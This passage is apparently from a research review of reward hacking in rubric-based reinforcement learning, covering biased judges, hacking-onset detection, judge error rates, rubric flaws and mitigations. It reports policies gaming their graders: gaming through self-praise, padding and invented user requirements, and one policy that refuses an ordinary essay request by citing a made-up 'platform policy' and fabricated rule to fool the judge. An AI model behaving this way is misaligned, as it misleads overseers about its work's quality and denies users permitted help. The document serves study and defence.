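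β · p(1 − p) · (average reward with the feature − average reward without it).

A rare feature spreads slowly at first because the factor p(1 − p) is 25 times as large when p is 50% as when it is 1%. Sampling also makes progress uneven. If 1% of replies contain a compliment, 85% of groups of 16 rollouts have none, so training can't reward compliments in those groups.

The difference in average reward between replies with and without a compliment reflects quality as well as the judge's bias. If the bonus for a compliment is 0.10 but replies with one are worse by 0.15 on average, weak optimisation makes compliments rarer. Strong optimisation can still make them more common, because exp(βr) gives extra weight to the highest rewards. Suppose all replies without a compliment earn 0.3, while 10% of replies with one earn 1 and the rest earn 0, for an average of 0.1. With β = 1, the average of exp(βr)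 is 1.17 with a compliment (m_1) and 1.35 without (m_0), so compliments become rarer. With β = 5, m_1 is 15.7 and m_0 is 4.5, so compliments become more common.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy, defined as agreement with a user's false belief. For each factual question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies received a higher average reward. They then had an ordinary model write N replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had received the higher average reward and less common on the others. The test used scalar reward models and didn't train the policy, but it confirms that the difference in average reward predicts whether agreement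 becomes more or less common.

### A judge with a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which features the judge favours. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment in which they choose the bias themselves. One judge scores each answer against a rubric. A second judge checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature, and the policy's reward is

biased score = clean score + α · bonus,

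where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. In the main runs α was 0.5. The clean score runs from 0 to 1, so a mediocre answer with the feature could earn as much as a perfect answer without it.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B with different instructions. The researchers used two datasets, HealthBench's medical conversations and VerInstruct, which tests whether answers follow instructions. On each dataset they tried four biases:

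- The lexical bias favoured certain words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and "feel free" on HealthBench.
- The tone bias favoured good wishes and reassuring closings.
- The self-praise bias favoured statements that the answer was good or met the request.
- The format bias favoured a fixed structure, on VerInstruct a division into three parts.

Six of the eight runs showed reward hacking, with the biased score continuing to rise while the clean score fell or levelled off. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues attribute these exceptions to how rarely those features appear in answers to such prompts. More training might have produced hacking in these two runs too.

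The clean judge presumably has its own biases, so its score doesn't measure quality alone. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. Random errors of this size would largely cancel over many answers, but a consistent error wouldn't, and the average difference doesn't show which kind these are.

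### When hacking begins

Wang and colleagues dated the onset of hacking using two signals: the average difference between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers in which a program found the chosen feature. The onset is the first step at which both signals, smoothed over five steps, exceed their thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, took the most common result as the reference onset, and reported the full range.

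The first signal equals, by construction, 0.5 times the share of answers that received the bonus, so its thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 correspond to 16 to 24% of answers. The thresholds for the second signal lie between 15 and 30%. The onset therefore marks when about a fifth of the answers have the feature. A policy could reach it while its clean score was still rising.

### Which preferences training finds first

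Wang and colleagues call the ease with which training finds a bias its discoverability, and measure it by the onset. They compare it with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps:

OR = (odds of the feature among successful answers) / (odds of the feature among unsuccessful answers).

An answer counts as successful if its clean score exceeds 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and a ratio below 1 means it is less common. For example, if the ratio is 0.53 and 10% of successful answers contain self-praise, about 17% of unsuccessful ones do.

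| Dataset and bias | Odds ratio | Reference onset | Range over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | step 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | step 301 | 301–443 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 | 478–492 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | step 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | step 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 | 460–466 |

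Within each dataset, biases with a higher ratio took hold earlier. This agrees with Shapira and colleagues' formula, since a feature that accompanies good answers gains from their quality as well as from the bonus. The order isn't exact across datasets: the lexical bias on VerInstruct has the highest ratio but took hold later than two of the HealthBench biases.

The odds ratio of 0.53 is unlikely to explain the whole delay. If 30% of answers without self-praise succeeded, about 19% of those with it would. This loss of quality is modest compared with a bonus of 0.5, yet self-praise took about four times as many steps as the lexical bias on VerInstruct. Differences in initial frequency could have a larger effect. With a constant bonus, a feature that starts in 0.1% of answers needs about 3.5 times as many rounds to reach 20% as one that starts in 5%. The comparison doesn't hold initial frequency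 fixed, so it can't separate the two causes.

Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus and say the relationship held throughout. But they did this for only one bias per dataset, and the results don't support the claim well. With a bonus of 0.3, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), but its onset came later (step 316 against 133). The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0, and at all three bonus sizes when they calculated the ratios from the first 30 steps instead of 60.

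Early discovery of a feature could also partly cause its high odds ratio. If both the feature and success become more common during the first 60 steps, pooling those steps can raise the ratio even if the two are unrelated at each step.

### How fast the habit spreads

Exploitability is how fast the policy increases its use of a feature after onset. In every run except format on VerInstruct, use of the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. To find out why format was slower, Wang and colleagues asked the original Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, 300 times per bias. It succeeded in 100% of attempts for the lexical bias, 99% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format. They conclude that a policy exploits a bias more slowly when it has trouble producing the feature.

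This is plausible, but the only evidence is one slow run. The three-part structure may also conflict with the instructions in VerInstruct's prompts, which would reduce the structure's advantage even for a policy that could produce it easily.

The size of the bonus had a surprisingly small effect once 20% of answers had the favoured feature. On VerInstruct, the share of answers with the favoured format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. On HealthBench, the lexical feature reached 20% at step 139 with the smallest bonus and at step 80 with the largest. The rise from 20% to 60% then took 29 steps with the smallest bonus and 20 with the largest. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes, because it can make small and large bonuses count almost equally. But even 0.3 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, so the experiment doesn't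 show how quickly a policy would exploit a natural preference worth a few hundredths of a point.

### What the policy loses

Wang and colleagues then tested the trained policies on HealthBench, on IFBench, a test of following instructions, and on the general benchmark Arena-Hard.

| Bonus during training | HealthBench after HealthBench training | Arena-Hard after HealthBench training | IFBench after VerInstruct training | Arena-Hard after VerInstruct training |
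|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 10.3 | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| None | 47.4 | 10.6 | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Lexical | 44.4 | 10.5 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Tone | 43.2 | 10.7 | – | – |
| Format | – | – | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

On HealthBench, the policies trained with the lexical and tone biases scored slightly higher than the untrained model, but they gained less than half as much as the clean run. The policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 6.7 points below the untrained model and 11.3 points below the clean run. On IFBench, all three biased policies did worse than the untrained model.

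Self-praise took hold last on both datasets and reduced answer quality the most. Its low odds ratio may help explain both results, since a feature that tends to accompany bad answers takes longer to increase reward and lowers quality more when it does. A developer who inspected either self-praise run at step 300 would have had little reason to expect such a large drop in quality.

Arena-Hard shows much less of the damage. After VerInstruct training, the self-praise policy scored two points higher than the clean one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hacked answers may mislead Arena-Hard's judge, which compares pairs of answers and could share the training judge's preference. But the self-praise policy trained on HealthBench scored two points lower than its clean counterpart, which we wouldn't expect if the judge simply preferred self-praise. Many of the other differences are small, so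 the benchmark may be insensitive to what changed.

### The same pattern without an added bonus

Natural biases also make the judges' scores diverge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of difficult HealthBench prompts. Both scores rose at first, but the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

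Such a divergence is to be expected when a policy exploits a fixed style bias. In CHERRL the bonus is fixed at 0.5, and the curves separate because more and more answers receive it. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed judge bias can't cause a divergence because it would only shift a curve by a constant, which is true of leniency but not of a bonus for a particular feature.

The reference judge could also contribute to the gap. If it penalizes a feature that the policy is learning, its score may fall even though readers would notice no decline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves alone can't rule out errors in the reference judge that change with the policy. They therefore also examined which criteria the training judge credited wrongly, and found signs of answers written to a template. Mistakes in checking individual criteria, which *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement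 Learning* (2026) also documents, can produce the same gap even when the judge has no preference for style.

CHERRL uses a separate, frozen judge to grade answers one at a time, whereas Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested both pointwise grading and pairwise comparison, but their judges were also separate models. They trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce the verdicts of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the reference judge. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered directly.

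When a judge answered directly, its scores for the policy approached the maximum while the reference score eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Before training, the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, had an agreement of 0.88 with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, where 1 is perfect. Giving it rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised the agreement to 0.90, but the policy still hacked it. The judge that answered directly again led to severe hacking in the pairwise version, which used round-robin win rates as rewards.

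With a reasoning judge, the reference score rose too. For one Llama policy, it grew slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, much like the S-shaped curve above. But when the researchers read about 100 of the policy's answers, they found it had learned to mislead the judges without doing what users asked. Its answers also won 89.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, judged by GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. This is much stronger evidence that judges can share a weakness than the small differences in CHERRL. It also means that a rising reference score doesn't rule out reward hacking.

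### Dating the onset from training logs

A developer usually has no clean score to compare with, and when the rewards are round-robin win rates, even the average reward stays flat. The change is still visible in the answers. For example, one medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" is just polite, but a rise in the share of such answers from almost none to most within 50 steps is suspicious.

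Wang and colleagues built an agent, RHDA, to look for such changes. It receives the step number, prompt, answer, rubric and total score of each rollout, but not how the total splits into clean score and bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the feature, counts how often the feature appears at several steps and then searches the period when that frequency rises. The best version, based on Qwen3.5-plus, used about 1.7 million tokens per log, which cost about five cents.

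Its estimates fell within the reference range in four of the six runs and were five and six steps too early in the other two. The average distance from the reference onset was 20 steps, mostly because of the gradual format run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301. Claude Code, a general programming agent, was off by 33 steps on average when it used the same Qwen model. Two simpler monitors judged samples from 16 fixed steps without comparing them and raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Giving one of them the scores didn't improve its estimates.

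RHDA was better at dating the change than at describing it. In the HealthBench run with the lexical bias, one version detected the "feel free" endings but labeled them self-praise, and another labeled them padding. A wrong description could lead a developer to write a rule against the wrong feature. In a development run with a different underlying model, the agent compared little more than the first and last steps and dated the onset to step 631 instead of the reference step, 116.

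The agent also had the complete log, including the late steps where the habit was obvious. This makes it useful for choosing an earlier version of the policy after training, but the test doesn't show how soon it would detect the habit during training. All six logs in RHDA's evaluation contained hacking, so its rate of false alarms is unknown. Wang and colleagues could estimate it by giving the agent logs from the clean runs and from the two biased runs in which no hacking appeared. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* instead uses the policy's own log-probabilities to detect when quality stops improving.

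## How answers can satisfy a rubric without being better

A judge that isn't biased toward compliments or headings can still reward a bad answer, either because it wrongly decides that the answer meets a criterion or because the rubric leaves out something important. A better judge makes fewer mistakes of the first kind, but it can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, May 2026) measures the two problems separately.

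### One reward and two training judges

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own list of weighted criteria. The reward is again a weighted share of the criteria, with g_k as the judge's verdict of 1 (criterion k holds) or 0. A negative weight w_k marks something to avoid, so the answer earns credit when that criterion doesn't hold:

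R = (sum of w_k · g_k over positive weights + sum of |w_k| · (1 − g_k) over negative weights) / (sum of all |w_k|).

Suppose the rubric for the job offer has three criteria: the answer suggests asking for more time (weight 5), it raises who would care for the father (weight 3), and it misstates employment law (weight −2). An answer that only suggests asking for more time scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. A longer answer also discusses the father's care but falsely claims that she legally has 14 days to reply to any offer. It scores (5 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.8 and wins, although she could lose the job by relying on the false claim.

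The judge made no mistake in this example. But if the short answer had added "family matters too" and a careless judge had counted that as mentioning the father's care, the answer's reward would have risen from 0.7 to 1.0. All the weights in Scale's data were positive, so a prohibition there is worded as something to reward: "the answer contains no incorrect statements".

The researchers chose training judges by having candidates grade the untrained policy's answers and comparing their verdicts with the majority vote of three reference judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives shares of all verdicts.

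| Candidate | Agrees, medical | Agrees, science | Wrongly accepts, medical | Wrongly accepts, science | Wrongly rejects, medical | Wrongly rejects, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

All three wrongly accept more often than they wrongly reject. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training judges, describes this as the usual pattern for rubrics. A policy can exploit wrong acceptances because they reward content the answer doesn't contain. Mahmoud and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the strong training judge and GPT-4o-mini as the weak one. They did four main runs, one for each judge in each of two domains, with otherwise identical settings.

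### How much of the new credit is wrong

Every 25 steps, the panel graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts in each domain. The reference reward uses the same formula as the training reward, but with the panel's unanimous verdicts. Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply. The reference reward on medical prompts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, so the policy kept most of its early improvement.

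To see what the policy was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, those that the training judge accepts now but rejected 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

If the new credits have a total weight of 100 and the panel unanimously rejects 65 of it, the rate is 65%.

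| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. They earned higher reference rewards than the 7-billion-parameter model, but just as large a share of their new credit was wrong.

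The exploitation rate, the share of new credits that are wrong, can rise even if the policy finds no new way to mislead the judge. Answers and verdicts vary between checks, so some criteria gain credit by chance. Suppose 100 criteria gain credit by chance in every interval, 70 of them wrongly. Early in training, the policy also gains 80 credits through real improvement, so the rate is 70/180, or 39%. When real improvement falls to 8 credits, the rate is 70/108, or 65%. A widening gap between the two reward curves is better evidence of hacking. Chance credits can't keep widening that gap, because at a steady level as many credits are lost as gained.

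Results were similar on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained model scored 21.4%. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. The researchers say the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its gain, but their scores give 19%.

Yang and colleagues also trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but they counted all wrongly credited criteria, not just new ones. Late in training, GPT-4o-mini accepted many criteria that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected. These made up about 40% of all criteria for an 8-billion-parameter policy and 58% for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

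### Three ways to misread a criterion

The four Scale runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on what the training judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three types. The table applies each type to the job question.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
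| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Suggests asking for more time and explains how to word the request | The suggestion alone |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Tells her to find out what care her brother can give | "You'll want to think about your family" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Recommends asking for a later deadline to reply | A recommendation to ask for a later starting date |

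Judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, although their instructions required every part to be met. The exception was a list introduced by "such as" or "including", where one item was enough. Some disagreements may therefore be about whether a list gives examples or requirements.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of basic limits in checking rubrics. The rubrics themselves could also explain the similarity, since both judges used the same lists of criteria, and a list with many two-part criteria can lead any judge to give partial credit. Wang and colleagues, who built CHERRL, object that this kind of work documents judges' failures without finding their causes.

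*MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases in which a judge rewards an answer that lacks the required information. This credit affects which rollouts GRPO reinforces. If "think about your family" gets the same score as "find out what care your brother can give", the useful sentence gives its answer no advantage. If the vague answer also meets an easy criterion that the useful one misses, training favors the vague answer.

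A policy can also earn credit by claiming that its answer satisfies the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy did this increasingly often, even when the answer lacked the derivation or explanation the prompt requested. By step 600, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, the rubric scores provided no signal for favoring one answer over another, whether or not the answers deserved full marks. Moonshot's ban on self-praise addresses the same behavior.

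### What a stronger judge changes

The stronger judge clearly reduced hacking in Scale's runs, but those runs lasted only about 475 steps. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the Llama policy that misled gpt-oss-120b made its fastest progress after 700 to 1,000 steps.

When a user asked this model for an essay of at least 350 words on habits worth changing, it refused, saying "platform policy" forbade it. It then marked the end of the response, added a note saying the refusal was correct, and quoted a made-up rule against this exact request. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

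The policy had trained against a small judge that learned from gpt-oss-120b and gave one overall score without a checklist. Such a refusal would probably earn few points on a rubric of specific medical facts. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the flat exploitation rates under gpt-oss-120b would have lasted.

Liu and colleagues also varied how much their 8-billion-parameter judge reasoned. Its agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers was 0.80 when it used an average of 43 reasoning tokens, 0.86 with 200 and 0.89 with 982. Policies trained with the 43-token judge showed worse hacking than those trained with the 200-token judge, and both judges produced weaker policies on average than the 982-token judge. A judge of the same size trained only with reinforcement learning, without first imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, also reached 0.86 agreement, but the policies trained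 with it hacked it.

Training a judge to imitate the reference judge's reasoning may raise the reference score because the judge copies the reference judge's weaknesses too. The policy then learns to exploit the weaknesses that both judges have. This raises both the training reward and the reference score, even if the answers are no better.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Three frontier judges are expensive to run at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's own instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. Then they calculate how probable those answers are for the same policy with and without the rubric:

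Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it).

If a typical token in these answers has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, Δ is ln(0.40/0.50) = −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, Δ becomes −0.11. A value near zero means that the policy writes much the same with or without the rubric. The negative of Δ estimates the KL divergence per token between answering with the rubric and answering without it.

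Within each run, the correlation between Δ and the reference reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly in any case, so the timing of their peaks is a better test. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the reference reward in all four runs. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the final step in every run, so under the weak judge it didn't indicate when to stop training.

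The researchers also checked that Δ had a stable target. In the medical run with the weak judge, answers written with the rubric in view earned a reference reward of at least 0.75 throughout. Length doesn't explain the signal, since answers lengthened most under the weak judge, where Δ stalled.

However, the practical gain was small. In the medical runs with the weak judge and policies of three sizes, stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13 points of reference reward out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when stopping at the peak of the training judge's reward.

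### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On 432 prompts, there was a majority winner both with and without the rubric. On 304 of these, the majority favoured the trained model when the judges had the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't.

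Without the rubric, the judges also rated both answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Δ kept moving towards zero until the end of this run, so it showed no sign of a problem. It measures whether the policy has learned to follow the rubric, so it can't be used to detect flaws in the rubric itself.

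The researchers attribute this to what the criteria reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer, or a feature of style. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a sentence telling the user to see a doctor is easy for the policy to add.

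This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list what good advice about the job offer should mention, but probably won't think to add that the answer mustn't bury the advice under a history of employment law.

A stronger judge also reduced the fall in overall quality, from about 2.3 points to 1 in medicine and from about 1.7 to 0.3 in science. But the science policy trained with the stronger judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version when the judges didn't have the rubric.

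### Whether the trained answers are really worse

The judges without the rubric were still told to assess completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. So the reversal partly reflects two different standards, one of which explicitly favours brevity.

The instructions also based the factual correctness score on the number of errors, with one or two earning a 5 and three or four earning a 3. If one claim in 20 is wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error and scores 5, while an answer with 60 claims contains three and scores 3, even though its claims are just as reliable. Consistent with this, the study found that when the policy met more presence criteria on a prompt, its answer tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a larger share of false ones (−0.01).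 Three false statements may well be worse for a patient than one, but the lower score doesn't mean that training made the policy less knowledgeable.

The reversal was much weaker when the same policy answered HealthBench prompts. Its overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts that had a majority winner under both methods. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the rubrics' balance can't explain the smaller fall in ratings, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges rating its answers couldn't see them. A smaller increase in length is a more likely reason, since answers became 1.7 times as long on these prompts and 2.8 times as long on the others.

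No human compared the trained and untrained answers, but experts labeled about 3,200 criteria in each domain as met or not met in answers by GPT-4 models. On a measure of agreement with these labels, where 100 is perfect, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 and 80.1, about as well as the panel. When gpt-oss-120b credits a criterion that the panel rejects, either could be right, so some of the 15–28% "exploitation" measured for it may be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues consider their rates lower bounds because they require the panel to reject a criterion unanimously. However, the unanimous verdicts matched the experts no better than the individual judges did.

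The researchers trained each configuration only once, so chance in training could account for some of the differences between runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeats the comparison with three runs per domain, using newer Qwen3 policies and a different training judge. It reports how often two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model:

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
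|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The reversal in medicine is therefore not due to chance in a single run. In dialogue and writing, both judges preferred the trained policy. In science, the two judges disagreed almost completely, which is a good reason not to treat a frontier model's preference as conclusive evidence of quality.

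The same paper has better evidence about the cause than Scale, whose explanation rests on correlations. Scale found that the policy met more presence criteria while its answers became longer and contained more errors. The paper reports an experiment in which researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

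They blame the summing of criteria more than missing criteria. Under a weighted sum, a policy can make up for one crucial omission with several easy additions. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, including one against burying the referral. Shortening the trained answers by 42% left their scores on the physicians' criteria about the same. Requiring related criteria to be met together, without changing their wording, recovered a third of the loss. The long answer to the job question also won, even though the rubric penalised its false claim. An incomplete rubric is therefore one cause, but a rubric can also include the right criterion and give it too little influence.

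### Rubrics for tasks that cannot be done

A rubric can require something that no honest answer could contain. Suppose a woman asks for the exact probability that her father will recover by spring, as a single number without hedging. A model that writes a rubric from this request may assign most of the points for giving a number, even though she has told it nothing that supports one.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, built 169 tasks of this kind. Each has a small packet of documents, a question that the packet can't settle, and a certificate listing what an honest answer must and must not claim. Their test works as follows:

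1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the packet, without seeing the certificate.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as highly as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and a prepared honest answer under the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the attacking answer against the certificate.

The attack succeeds if its answer scores at least as high as the honest one and violates the certificate.

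One task asks for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, to one decimal place. The packet reports no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on prevention for "0.0%" because no trials exist. The attacking answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the packet supports no such number, scored 36. The judge applied the rubric as written, but the rubric treated missing evidence as evidence of no effect.

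Attacks succeeded on 8% of 150 tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rubrics and 26% when GPT-5.4-mini did, the lowest and highest rates among eleven rubric writers. On 45 hard tasks, the range was 36% to 98%, but Qin and colleagues had chosen these tasks because attacks had already succeeded against at least two of three rubric writers. They also tested a generic rubric that rewards decisive answers and penalises hedging, and attacks succeeded against it on 64% of the hard tasks. Attacks succeeded at least as often against seven of the eleven writers. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can guide the attacker.

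An extra instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. It lowered the rate on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. The changes for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance.

These rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers. With the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. No attack succeeded against rubrics derived from the certificates, but that result is partly circular because the checker used the same certificates.

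Qin and colleagues did not train a policy, and their attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy usually learns about it only through rewards. They also ran a small test without an attacker, in which Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks. On five tasks, none of the answers was honest. On the other 13, the answer that scored highest under the rubric was always honest. A flawed rubric can therefore pick an honest answer from a few ordinary ones. But reinforcement learning samples far more answers and reinforces those that score well, so this test doesn't rule out that a policy would find the flaw during training.

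### What carries over to a model comparing its own answers

Scale's training judge was a separate model that checked one answer at a time, criterion by criterion. Kimi K2's critic is the policy itself, and it compares two answers and decides how much each criterion counts. Scale's experiments don't justify applying the exploitation rates or the 78.4% to a system like this. The 90.2% doesn't apply either, because Moonshot's core rubrics favour short, relevant answers, and Scale's lists gave those qualities little weight.

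A critic comparing answers probably misreads criteria in the same ways, since it still has to recognise whether each answer does what the criterion asks. Comparison could help when only one answer is complete. For example, it is easy to see the difference between a reply that explains how to word the request for more time and one that only suggests making it. How often a critic errs also depends on the model, and Scale's candidates had error rates from 7% to 38% on the medical criteria.

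These mistakes would be harder to find in K2's training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one can derive a preference between two answers from their scores on each criterion, but can't recover the scores from the preference. Knowing only that A beat B therefore isn't enough to calculate an exploitation rate. The judge in Jia and colleagues' Open Rubric System scores every criterion in writing, so a reference judge could check each score.

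An incomplete rubric is a problem for any judge that follows it. K2's core criteria don't cover truth, so the reply with the invented 14-day rule could win on clarity and tone. K2 is also free to follow its own priors, which might help, because Scale's panel noticed the padding and errors once it no longer had the rubric. Moonshot's preference for answers that make a choice resembles the generic rubric in *ImpossibleRubrics* that rewards decisiveness, and could have the same effect on questions with no supportable answer.

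The evidence for a reversal comes mainly from medicine. Moonshot uses its self-critique reward for creative writing and open-ended questions, which are closer to the dialogue and writing tasks on which both judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* preferred the trained policy. Scale's medical result therefore doesn't show that self-critique made K2's stories worse. But the two judges in that paper are also language models and may score the same styles highly as the training judge does.

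When a judge compares two answers, one can also win by meeting invented requirements that the other doesn't meet. A policy that Liu and colleagues trained with a pairwise reasoning judge learned to add requirements the user had never made and then satisfy them. When GPT-4.1 judged the answers on Arena-Hard, it tended to treat these requirements as the user's and favour the answer that met them. In the same way, a reply to the job question could state that the woman had asked for a table of pros and cons, supply one, and beat the three-sentence reply because that reply had no table.

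## How rubrics are changed to resist reward hacking

Once developers see a policy exploit a rubric, they can add a rule against the trick, as Moonshot did for opening compliments and self-praise. But such a rule may also penalise good answers, and it doesn't stop tricks nobody has noticed. Researchers have therefore tried writing new criteria during training, hiding part of the rubric at each step, and attacking the rubric before training starts.

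### Rules against known tricks

Models other than K2 also praise their own answers. According to *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Zenan Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that policies trained on rubrics develop a habit of self-praise. An answer might include the sentence "The following advice is the most relevant", and the grader would often grade the answer as if this were true. Moonshot's second rule covers sentences like this.

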